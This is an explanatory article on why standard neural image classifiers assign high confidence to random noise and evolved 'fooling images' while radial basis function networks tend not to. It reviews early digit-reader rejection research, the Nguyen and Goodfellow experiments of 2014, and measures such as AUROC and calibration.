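# Confident answers to meaningless images: ordinary neural classifiers compared with radial basis function networks

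## Rubbish inputs, confidence and the two kinds of network

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each class on a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, and none for "this is not a digit". It still computes ten scores when the input is a square of random grey pixels. An ordinary neural network will often classify such a square as a digit with high confidence. A radial basis function (RBF) network, an older and less common design whose units respond only near points stored during training, can give low confidence to every digit.

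Little harm comes of a digit reader that mislabels static. The worry is about the same behaviour elsewhere, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the case of a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses when it ought to pass the difficult ones to a person. There is also a great deal of static to be wrong about. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of grey can take about 10^1888 forms, almost all of which look like static to a human eye, and training pins down the classifier's answers on some tens of thousands of them. (That count says nothing about how often static turns up in practice, which is presumably seldom.)

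### From scores to confidence

The raw score for a class is its logit. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If three classes have logits 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives softmax probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The largest probability, 0.79, is the classifier's confidence. Doubling the logits to 4, 0 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.96 without changing the ranking of the classes. The lowest possible softmax confidence over K classes is 1/K, which occurs when all the logits are equal. With ten digits, this uniform prediction assigns each digit a probability of 0.1.

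The output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0, 0, 0 and logits of −10, −10, −10 both give each class a probability of one third, so the output doesn't show whether all the scores were low. A class also doesn't need a large lead to get much of the probability. With ten classes, a logit 2.2 above nine equal logits gets half the probability, and one 5 above them gets 94 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that because the exponential grows fast, small additions to the logits can change the output a lot, and a uniform output for an unfamiliar input is uncommon.

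A designer can instead put each logit through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and treat every class as a separate yes-or-no question. The outputs then need not add up to 1. Logits of −10 give about 0.00005 for every class, which amounts to "none of these". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) therefore want a softmax to give nearly equal probabilities on a meaningless image, and separate sigmoids to give values near zero for every class. A designer can also keep the softmax and add an eleventh output, a rubbish class, for "none of the trained classes".

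A network's logits on static depend on its training. Training usually adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over the training images, of minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge explain that the aim is to reduce the number of errors, but this number is not differentiable, so gradient descent can't be used on it. Instead, "we pluck out of thin air a differentiable loss function" and hope that reducing it also reduces errors. Every term in the loss comes from a labelled training image, so none involves static unless someone adds static to the training set.

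### Static, altered pictures and unfamiliar things

Goodfellow and colleagues call degenerate inputs "rubbish class examples" when a person would put them in none of the trained classes. "Rubbish input" is the short form. A fooling image is a rubbish input found by searching for one that a particular network labels with high confidence. The name comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). One of the paper's methods starts from random pictures, mutates them, keeps whichever scores highest for each class and repeats this for many generations. Plain noise involves no search, but experiments since 2014 have found that many networks also label it with high confidence.

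An adversarial example, unlike a rubbish input, starts from a real picture that the network labels correctly. An attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the label. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which the network labels an altered picture of a lion as a library. That picture still has a correct label, lion, whereas none of the available labels is correct for static.

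Other inputs are clear pictures of things for which the classifier has no class, such as a letter Q shown to a digit reader. Nobody would call a Q a digit either, so only the word "degenerate" in the definition of rubbish excludes it. The distinction matters because a Q has strokes and a loop, as digits do, and static has neither, so a result about one kind of input may not hold for the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier separately on handwritten characters, typeface characters and shrunken black-and-white photographs, and then on synthetic noise. Researchers call all of these out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the training data; new pictures from the same source are in-distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase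 "out-of-distribution detection".

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include frogs and airplanes. The 2012 version of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

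### Weighted sums and stored points

A network receives an MNIST picture as a list of 784 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Ordinary units and radial units differ in how their output changes as that point moves.

A linear unit computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, by multiplying each number in the input x by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, then replaces any negative result with zero, so its output is max(0, w·x + b). A network of such units is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into regions and the logits inside each region are weighted sums of the pixels. A unit's output grows without limit as the input moves in the direction of the unit's weights, but stays the same however far the input moves at right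 angles to them. In 784 dimensions, 783 independent directions are at right angles to the weights.

An RBF unit stores a point μ, its centre, and its output depends only on the distance between the input and that centre. The common choice is the Gaussian unit,

exp(−γ‖x − μ‖²)

where ‖x − μ‖ is the straight-line distance and γ sets how quickly the response dies away. The output is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. A single dimension is enough to see the contrast. The ReLU unit max(0, 2x − 1) gives 1 at x = 1, then 5 at x = 3 and 19 at x = 10. A Gaussian unit with its centre at 1 and γ = 1 gives 1, then 0.02, then less than 10^−35.

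The claim that an RBF network stays unsure on static assumes a radial function that dies away with distance, such as the Gaussian. Some radial functions grow instead. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), who introduced the design in *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, also solve one of their examples with the multiquadric function, √(r² + c²), which increases with the distance r.

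Broomhead and Lowe came to the design from curve fitting. Suppose there are m training points x_j, each with a target value. Put a radial unit on every one of them and look for weights λ_j such that the sum

s(x) = λ_1 φ(‖x − x_1‖) + … + λ_m φ(‖x − x_m‖)

passes exactly through all the targets, where φ is the chosen radial function. This gives m linear equations in m unknowns, and results by the mathematician Charles Micchelli guarantee a unique solution for a large class of functions φ as long as the points are distinct. An exact fit also reproduces every error in the data, so Broomhead and Lowe suggest fewer centres than data points, a constant offset, and weights that make the squared error as small as possible. Once the centres stand, finding those weights is ordinary linear algebra. They contrast this with the layered networks of the time, which needed a slow iterative search that could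 stop at a poor solution.

Training a basic RBF network takes two stages. First, one chooses the centres, either by sampling the training images or by running the k-means algorithm, which assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes. After setting a width, one computes every unit's output on the training set and uses least squares to fit the readout, the layer of weights that connects the units to the class scores. Only this second stage uses the labels. For an input far from every centre, all the units' outputs are close to zero, so each class score is close to its offset.

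How much accuracy this costs seems to depend on the task. Nowlan, in *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning*, trained a network of 150 Gaussian units on 320 digits drawn by twelve people and tested it on 160 more. It got 94.0 per cent right, against 94.5 per cent for a network that Yann LeCun had designed specially for the task and that learned by backpropagation, the standard gradient method. On 160 digits that gap is about one picture. (Nowlan placed the centres with a softer relative of k-means, in which nearby centres share each image; with the hard assignment of k-means the figure was 90.1.)

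Wettschereck and Dietterich's *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations* reports a far wider gap on the task of working out the pronunciation of English words from their spelling. With k-means centres, the RBF network got 57.0 per cent of letters right, compared with 70.6 per cent for a backpropagation network. Using the labels to move the centres as well raised the RBF network's score to between 73 and 74 per cent. On this task, at least, the weaker result came from where the centres were, not from the radial units themselves. Later designs also train the centres, together with a deep network that feeds the RBF units. They measure distance between features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the picture, so the distance is only as informative as the features. If the earlier layers map very different pictures to nearly the same features,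 which researchers call feature collapse, the features of a picture of static can be very close to a stored centre.

### Measuring confidence on rubbish

The most direct measure of the problem is the share of rubbish inputs that get more than a set confidence. If a classifier gives two squares of static confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, that share is 100 per cent with the threshold at 0.5 and 50 per cent with it at 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues count an error whenever any class exceeds 0.5 on a noise image. Nguyen and colleagues report how many classes they could match with a picture at 99 per cent confidence or above. So one has to check the thresholds before comparing two papers' percentages. Even the same threshold is harder to reach when there are more classes, because a logit has to lead by 2.2 to reach 0.5 against nine equal rivals and by 6.9 against the 999 of ImageNet.

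The other common measure, AUROC, needs no fixed threshold and depends only on how the scores are ordered. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD one. The example has six pairs of a digit and a square of static. The digit has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is 0.80 against 0.95), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, though many papers report percentages. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a scale, which they call debatable and imprecise, on which 0.9 or above is excellent and anything below 0.6 fails.

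These measures can give very different results. If a network gave every digit a confidence of 0.99 and every square of static 0.95, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though all the static scored far above 0.5. Real classifiers come close to this. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed their digit classifier characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, its average confidence was 86 per cent, but the AUROC was 96 per cent because the confidence on real digits was usually higher still. Trusting the 86 per cent would be a mistake, but someone who had seen both groups of scores could choose a threshold that separated them fairly well. The share above a threshold is the first measure to check for whether a network is unsure on rubbish, since a high AUROC is compatible with confident answers throughout.

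AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so when static is rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. Small differences between papers deserve little weight. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists three papers that tested softmax confidence on the same pair of collections, CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, and reported 89.9, 90.6 and 91.8 per cent.

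Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated over a distribution of inputs if its stated probabilities match how often the labels are correct on those inputs. For example, it names the correct class for 80 per cent of the pictures on which its confidence is 0.8. Because the definition refers to a particular distribution, a digit reader can be well calibrated on MNIST's test images and badly calibrated on digits from another source. The definition alone does not determine whether a calibrated classifier must give a uniform prediction on static, for which no label is correct.

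## Digit readers that had to reject non-digits, 1989 to 1998

A machine that reads postcodes or cheque amounts receives a strip of handwriting, which software has to cut into single characters before a classifier can identify them. Some cuts go wrong. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a cheque reader in commercial use at American banks and lists the faulty images that such software passes to the classifier: stray marks, underlines, parts of neighbouring characters, and digits with a piece missing.

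The usual technique, heuristic over-segmentation, deliberately makes more cuts than needed so that the right ones are likely to be among them. The classifier scores every candidate piece, and the system keeps the combination with the best scores. The classifier therefore receives bad pieces, such as half of an 8, as well as whole digits. If the half gets a high score as a 3, the system may keep the wrong cut.

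Labelled examples of such failures were hard to collect because someone would have to decide consistently whether, for example, the right half of a 4 is a 1 or not a character at all. Enlarging a stray mark to the standard height could also make it look like a genuine 1, so LeCun and colleagues scaled each written amount as a whole. Most of these fragments consist of pen strokes, so they are more like a letter Q than like static.

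*An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Vasconcelos's 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, describes a case that Smieja and Mühlenbein had named the "dog-paw test". A dog puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit reader. The reader should reject the paw print, but according to Vasconcelos, many of the networks then in use did not guarantee this.

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Denker and LeCun examined the raw outputs of a ten-output digit network in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. These outputs were not probabilities, since they did not have to be positive or add up to 1. Building a softmax into the network during training had caused "numerous difficulties". Using digits that the network had not trained on, Denker and LeCun plotted the outputs for 0 and 1 against each other. They could divide the plane into a confident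 region for each digit and a "quite small" region for rejection. Because every plotted image was a digit, the plots show uncertainty between digits but not how the network responds to other images.

### Running a network backwards

One of the first detailed studies of the problem came from a German computing institute. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed a way to compute an input that produces a chosen output. (Williams had described the technique too, according to Vasconcelos.)

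Inversion adjusts the input picture and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. To find a picture that the network classifies as an 8, one sets the target to 1 for the output for 8 and 0 for all the others, feeds in a random pattern and measures the squared error between the outputs and the target. Backpropagation, carried one layer further than usual, gives the derivative of that error with respect to each pixel. Gradient descent then changes every pixel slightly to lower the error, and the process repeats until the error is small enough. Vasconcelos kept each pixel value a between 0 and 1 by writing it as a = 1/(1 + exp(−n)) and adjusting n.

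Linden and Kindermann note that the result of inversion depends on the starting pattern, because many different pictures can give the same outputs. Vasconcelos inverted networks he had trained on printed and handwritten digits from British envelopes. The resulting pictures were badly deformed, but the networks still accepted them as the digits 0 to 9. He first suspected that coding blank pixels as 0 was the cause, because a zero input leaves its weight unchanged during training, but coding them as −1 made no visible difference.

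He also measured how far the pictures were from real digits by multiplying each pixel of an inverted picture by the matching pixel of the average training picture for its class, then adding up the products. For the printed digits, an average picture multiplied by itself in this way gave about 222, averaged over the ten classes. The inverted pictures averaged about 47, and the one that the network classified as a 5 gave less than 2 out of a possible 214.

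These are fooling images, although that term only appeared about 25 years later. Inversion proves that such pictures exist, but it doesn't show how often one would appear without a deliberate search. But Vasconcelos cites a 1991 comparison by Lee in which a backpropagation network could give random shapes a high score as digits. An RBF network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by the stored pictures closest to it, readily rejected them. The three methods were about equally accurate on real digits.

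### Boundaries between the classes and around them

The ordinary network of the period was the multilayer perceptron, whose units pass a weighted sum through a sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off near 1 instead of growing indefinitely like a ReLU, but it stays near 1 however far the input moves. Each unit therefore splits the input space in two along a flat boundary and gives a high output to everything on one side.

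The other part of Vasconcelos's explanation is training. Backpropagation moves the boundaries to reduce the error on the training digits, so they end up between the classes. Putting a boundary on the far side of a class, away from the other classes, would not reduce this error because there are no training data there.

He showed this by training a network on two clusters of points in a plane, then testing it on a grid that covered the clusters and the area around them. He accepted a label only if the winning output exceeded the other by at least 0.65. (The outputs were separate sigmoids, so this margin is not a softmax confidence.) The network still labelled nearly the whole grid, including the far corners, and rejected only the points in the gap between the clusters. The results were similar with nine clusters.

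A multilayer perceptron can in principle draw a closed boundary around the inputs it accepts, provided it has enough hidden units, the units between the input and the output. In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved that if a network has no more sigmoid hidden units than input units, this boundary is open and the accepted region extends infinitely far.

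The case of two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the network accepts a point x in the plane whenever the score

a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + a_2 σ(w_2·x + b_2)

exceeds some threshold, where σ is the sigmoid. Start at an accepted point and look for a direction of travel in which neither term falls. The first term rises if the first weighted sum moves in the direction given by the sign of a_1, and likewise for the second. That makes two conditions, and a plane has two dimensions, so a suitable direction exists unless w_1 and w_2 are parallel. Along it the score never drops, and every further point is accepted too. If the weights are parallel, one can travel at right angles to both, and the score doesn't change at all.

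With a third unit, the network can accept a closed region. Each unit is a steep sigmoid for one side of a triangle, close to 1 on the inner side and close to 0 on the outer side. The network accepts a point only if the three outputs add up to more than 2.5. Outside the triangle, except close to an edge, at least one output is near 0, so the sum is at most about 2 and the accepted region is closed.

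A closed boundary for MNIST pictures, which have 784 pixels, thus needs at least 785 hidden units. Vasconcelos's main networks had 80 hidden units and 384 pixels, so the theorem rules out closed boundaries for them. More units make a closed boundary possible, but backpropagation does not particularly favor one. Gori and Scarselli also proved that deciding whether a given network's boundaries are closed is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network.

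They conclude that multilayer perceptrons are "definitely not adequate" where rejection must be reliable. For images, this conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an unbounded region is cut off at the edge of that range. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the static within the range gets a high score.

The concern was greatest for verification, where a machine has to confirm that an input belongs to a single class. On his research page at the University of Siena, Scarselli gives the example of recognizing a five-euro banknote, for which nobody can assemble a complete collection of images that are not five-euro notes. For such tasks he prefers an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer of hidden units. The machine accepts an input if the copy is good. Because sigmoid hidden units have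 bounded outputs, the copy cannot match an input with large enough values, so the accepted region is always bounded.

### Training with rubbish

If the problem is that the training set has no examples from outside the classes, one can add some. Vasconcelos calls this negative training and traces it to Linden and Kindermann. One can either add an output unit for rejection and train it to respond to random patterns, or keep the original outputs and train them all to stay low on such patterns. Vasconcelos says that *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) used the same approach.

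The method works in two dimensions. When Vasconcelos surrounded his two clusters with a ring of negative points, the network formed closed regions around the clusters. But he had placed the ring by hand, and with images of 384 pixels, the space around the clusters is far too large to cover this way. He also doubted that random patterns would represent the inputs a real machine had to reject.

He tested this by training each network on 1,000 handwritten digits, adding random black-and-white patterns for the negative version, and measuring recognition on 2,000 other digits. For rejection he used 7,800 handwritten letters, 300 for each letter of the alphabet. This was a severe test because some letters have the same shape as digits. In one run, which required the highest output to lead the next by 0.25, the ordinary network accepted 288 of the 300 Os as 0 and 261 of the 300 Zs as 2. A classifier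 that uses only shape could do little to avoid these errors.

The effect of negative training looked erratic to Vasconcelos. With a required lead of 0.15, it raised the share of letters rejected from 17 to 28 per cent, but at 0.65 the share fell from 64 to 60. However, the same required lead can be stricter for one network than for another. At 0.65 the ordinary network correctly read only 72.9 per cent of the digits, against 78.4 per cent for the network with negative training. When the two networks are compared at roughly equal digit recognition, the one with negative training usually rejected more letters, by up to ten percentage points. These figures are the best that Vasconcelos obtained with the method. They measure the rejection of letters, although the negative training patterns were noise. Experiments that began in the 2010s tested how such training affects the response to noise itself.

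### An RBF network on the same digits

Vasconcelos expected RBF networks to do well because a Gaussian unit responds only near its centre. On two-dimensional data, his RBF network formed closed regions around the clusters in both the two-cluster and nine-cluster problems.

For the handwritten digits he tried 100, 500 and 1,000 Gaussian units, and only the largest network matched the other classifiers in accuracy. It had one unit for each of the 1,000 training digits, much like the exact interpolation Broomhead and Lowe began with. He solved for the readout weights directly with a pseudo-inverse, the matrix form of least squares.

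He also built a compromise network whose units compute a weighted sum, as ordinary units do, but pass it through a Gaussian instead of a sigmoid. Each unit responds along an endless strip, and its output falls off on both sides. This network needed only 80 hidden units, the same as the ordinary one. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of digits read correctly, followed by the percentage of letters rejected.

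| Required lead | Ordinary network | Negative training | Gaussian on weighted sum | RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 / 0 | 91.5 / 0 | 91.0 / 0 | 91.1 / 0 |
| 0.15 | 89.4 / 17 | 87.2 / 28 | 87.5 / 36 | 85.7 / 44 |
| 0.25 | 88.2 / 25 | 86.2 / 36 | 86.7 / 44 | 80.3 / 63 |
| 0.35 | 84.4 / 32 | 80.3 / 48 | 83.5 / 55 | 74.9 / 74 |
| 0.45 | 80.8 / 46 | 79.4 / 56 | 77.6 / 65 | 66.7 / 82 |
| 0.55 | 81.3 / 48 | 80.2 / 53 | 71.4 / 76 | 55.8 / 89 |

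The RBF network is clearly better than the ordinary network at rejecting letters. When both read about 80 per cent of the digits, the RBF network rejects 63 per cent of the letters and the ordinary network 46 to 48 per cent. The RBF network also misreads fewer digits, 1.4 per cent against 2.6 to 3.0. Comparing the networks along a row, at the same lead, is less fair because the RBF network also rejects more digits. At a lead of 0.15, it rejects 44 per cent of the letters and the ordinary network 17 per cent.

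The compromise network does about as well as the RBF network by this standard. Both reject 44 per cent of the letters, with the compromise network reading 86.7 per cent of the digits correctly and the RBF network 85.7 per cent. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995), in *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks*, therefore propose it as one of two more reliable versions of the ordinary network. Much of the benefit seems to come from units whose response dies away, even if it does so only in some directions.

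Gaps of a few points are not very reliable here. The ordinary network reads slightly more digits with a required lead of 0.55 than with 0.45. A stricter rule can't increase the number of digits a single trained network reads, so the rows must come from separate training runs.

Vasconcelos also tried attaching stored points to an ordinary network as a check. Each "guard unit" holds the average picture of a group of training digits from one class, and overrules the network if the input is too far from that average. With several guard units per class and no required lead, the combination rejected 28 per cent of the letters and read 89.4 per cent of the digits.

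### When every radial unit is silent

Vasconcelos described a weakness of the RBF network. When every Gaussian unit's output is near zero, the class scores reduce to their offsets. Training never covers this case because each training digit is close to some centre.

He constructed an example with two inputs, two classes and two Gaussian units, centred at (−0.99, 0.99) and (0.67, −0.65). If h_1 and h_2 are the units' outputs, the class outputs are

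class 1: σ(3.85 h_1 − 3.96 h_2 + 1.13)

class 2: σ(−3.63 h_1 + 3.57 h_2 − 0.96)

At the first centre, where h_1 is close to 1 and h_2 is close to 0, the output is about 0.99 for class 1 and 0.01 for class 2. Near the second centre, class 2 has the high output and class 1 the low one. Far from both centres, h_1 and h_2 are close to 0 and only the offsets remain, so the output is σ(1.13), or 0.76, for class 1 and σ(−0.96), or 0.28, for class 2. The network therefore assigns class 2 a closed region around its own points and class 1 the rest of the plane.

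The gap is 0.48, so a required lead of 0.5 would just catch this case, but a required lead of 0.45 would not. Vasconcelos designed the weights to produce the fault and never saw it in his experiments with digits. The example still shows that local units are not enough by themselves, because the offsets decide what the network outputs on static.

He suggested checking, after training, what the network outputs when every hidden unit is near 0. If some class scores high in this silent state, one can reject any input whose total activation is below a threshold set using held-out digits from the known classes. Another option is to add an output for spurious patterns and train it directly on the silent state. This requires no collection of random images, because all images that leave every hidden unit near 0 give the readout nearly the same input.

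### LeNet-5's radial outputs

The cheque reader of LeCun and colleagues put its radial units at the other end of the network. Its classifier, LeNet-5, is a convolutional network, in which small units apply the same weights at every position in the picture. After several such layers comes a layer of 84 ordinary units, whose outputs x_1 to x_84 describe the picture. The ten output units are radial, and each computes the squared distance between these features and a stored code for its digit:

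y_i = (x_1 − w_i1)² + … + (x_84 − w_i84)²

Unlike a Gaussian unit's output, this unit's output is 0 at its centre and grows with distance, so LeCun and colleagues treat y_i as a penalty for digit i. The network chooses the digit with the lowest penalty.

They wrote the codes by hand. Each code has 84 values of +1 or −1, which form a drawing of the character on a grid 7 pixels wide and 12 high. The drawings are useful for a full character set, where a capital O, a small o and a zero get similar codes and hence similar penalties, so later software can use the context to choose between them. They have no special advantage for digits alone.

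LeCun and colleagues also chose RBF units because classifiers often have to reject non-characters. They thought RBF units better suited to this than sigmoids because they are "activated within a well-circumscribed region of their input space", and an untypical pattern is more likely to fall outside that region. That input space is made up of the 84 features, though, so feature collapse in the earlier layers could still put a picture of static close to the code for a 3.

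One of the training losses in the paper gives rubbish a place of its own. For a single training picture it is

y_correct + log(exp(−j) + exp(−y_0) + … + exp(−y_9))

where j is a positive constant. This equals minus the logarithm of

exp(−y_correct) / (exp(−j) + exp(−y_0) + … + exp(−y_9))

which is a softmax over the negative penalties with one extra term in the sum. The extra term stands for a background class that LeCun and colleagues call "rubbish", and its probability is exp(−j) divided by the same sum.

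With j = 10, if the 3 has a penalty of 2 and every other digit has a penalty of 50, the probability of a 3 is above 0.999. If the penalty of the 3 rises to 10, the 3 and rubbish each have a probability of 0.5. At 12, the 3 has a probability of 0.12 and rubbish 0.88. If all 84 features are 0, each is at distance 1 from a +1 or a −1, so every digit has a penalty of 84 and the probability of rubbish is practically 1. Without the constant, the probabilities of the ten digits would have to sum to 1 however large their penalties were.

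The network learns this without any images of non-digits. Every term in the loss comes from a labelled digit, and j sets a fixed level above which a penalty counts as too large. Minimising the loss lowers the correct digit's penalty and raises the others. j also limits how far the others rise, because once a wrong digit's penalty is well above j, its term in the sum is negligible and training almost stops raising it.

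An RBF network that worked directly on pixels was much less accurate than LeNet-5 on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues gave the network 1,000 Gaussian units, 100 for each digit, and placed them with a version of k-means. Its error was 3.6 per cent, compared with 0.95 per cent for LeNet-5. LeNet-5 also uses radial units, so the gap does not show that radial units are less accurate. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,000 sigmoid units had an error of 4.5 per cent, and one with two hidden layers had about 3 per cent. The large improvement came with the convolutional layers in LeNet-5.

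LeCun and colleagues compared the classifiers' ability to reject doubtful inputs by counting how many MNIST digits each had to reject before its error on the rest fell to 0.5 per cent. This measures uncertainty about which digit an image shows, so it doesn't test their argument about non-characters. One result did favour stored points. Replacing the last layer of LeNet-4, a smaller relative of LeNet-5, with a nearest-neighbour classifier didn't improve the error rate, but it reduced the number of digits the network had to reject.

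## Fooling images and plain noise, 2014 to 2016

In December 2014 two groups published studies of rubbish inputs, and this time the networks they tested included some that could label photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which could run for thousands of generations, to find fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their networks squares of random numbers, without any search, and the networks confidently labelled most of them.

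### Breeding pictures against a network

Nguyen and colleagues tested two ready-made convolutional networks from Caffe, a software package for training neural networks. One was a version of AlexNet trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs. The other was LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94 per cent on MNIST.

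The name suggests LeNet-5 and its radial outputs. Nguyen and colleagues mention only a "minor difference" from the original, ReLUs instead of sigmoids, but the output layer was a larger difference. In Caffe's tutorial for this network, the last layer computes ten weighted sums of 500 features, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The tutorial's training settings, such as a starting learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64 images, match the ones Nguyen and colleagues report, so this is almost certainly the network they fooled. It had no stored codes and no constant representing rubbish, so its failure isn't evidence against LeNet-5's radial units.

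At each step, the evolutionary search copies one of the best pictures so far, changes the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for any class than that class's current best picture, the copy replaces that picture, even if its parent was the best for a different class. The search uses only the network's output probabilities, not its weights.

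A picture's encoding determines how it can change. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a separate number that starts out random. Each number has a 10 per cent chance of changing at first, and this chance halves every thousand generations. The resulting pictures look like static. The indirect encoding evolves a small formula that computes each pixel's shade from its position. A sine of the vertical position makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom, and a Gaussian of the horizontal position makes the left and right halves match. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and an ImageNet network often labelled those pictures much as the visitors did. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own search would also produce recognisable pictures.

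On MNIST it produced static and abstract strokes. With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find a picture for each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. By 200 generations the median confidence was 99.99 per cent with either encoding.

ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence over the thousand classes was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had a picture at 99 per cent or above. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations, about as high as AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs that it labelled correctly. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives the median for those photographs as 86.7 per cent, and for all the test photographs as 60.3 per cent.

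According to *Fooling Code*, a copy of the experiments' software on GitHub, 200 generations on MNIST take about five minutes on an ordinary four-core machine. Running 5,000 generations on ImageNet takes four days on 128 cores, or about 12,000 hours of processor time.

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent on the pixels, a method close to Linden and Kindermann's inversion. They started from the average ImageNet picture with very faint noise added, and again reached 99.99 per cent confidence on mostly unrecognisable pictures.

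The evolved patterns often contained features of the class the network assigned to them. Across runs, the pictures that LeNet labelled as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The picture for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that separate a class from the others, and can leave out the rest of the object. Many patterns also repeated one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that it was adding up local evidence and making little use of the overall shape.

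The search did worst on cats and dogs, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the network was trained on more images of cats and dogs, which made it harder to fool. The second is that similar classes compete within the softmax, since a pattern that raises the logit for a Japanese spaniel probably also raises the one for a Blenheim spaniel, which splits the probability between them. If the second explanation is right, some of the low confidences for individual breeds don't imply a low total probability for dogs.

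### Trying the pictures on other networks

A fooling image might work only because of a quirk in one network. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved images to fool one, and ran them through the other.

For ImageNet, the second network gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the patterns, averaged over both directions, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from random labels. For MNIST the figure was 46.0 per cent, compared with 10 per cent. But *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that both networks gave the same label with more than 99 per cent confidence on only 6.1 per cent of the ImageNet patterns and 27.3 per cent of the MNIST ones. So the patterns contain features that separately trained networks share, but much of the extreme confidence came from fitting the picture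 to one network.

Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 per cent of the patterns evolved to fool GoogLeNet, a newer and more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave the intended label to 17.3 per cent of those evolved to fool AlexNet.

One possible defence is to average several networks and trust only the answers they agree on. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three networks of different designs and ran the search against the average. After 4,000 generations, it had found patterns that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2 per cent. An average of 90 per cent requires at least 70 per cent from each network, so in those 231 cases all three gave the same class the highest probability. Averaging made the search harder but didn't stop it. The experiment doesn't show how an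 ensemble would respond to plain noise, or to pictures evolved against only one of its members.

### Ten thousand squares of noise

Goodfellow and colleagues sampled 10,000 images of 784 numbers each from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They tested several MNIST classifiers on these images, using 0.5 as the threshold for an error. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they sampled 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers each.

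Three of the networks used maxout units, which compute several weighted sums and output the largest, so these networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks. Softmax regression has no hidden units and computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class.

| Classifier | Training data | Noise pictures above 0.5 | Mean confidence on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
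| Maxout, sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | undefined |
| Convolutional maxout, softmax output | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression has no hidden layers and still classified most of the noise as digits, so the problem does not require depth. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to the fact that all these classifiers except the RBF network respond almost linearly to their input.

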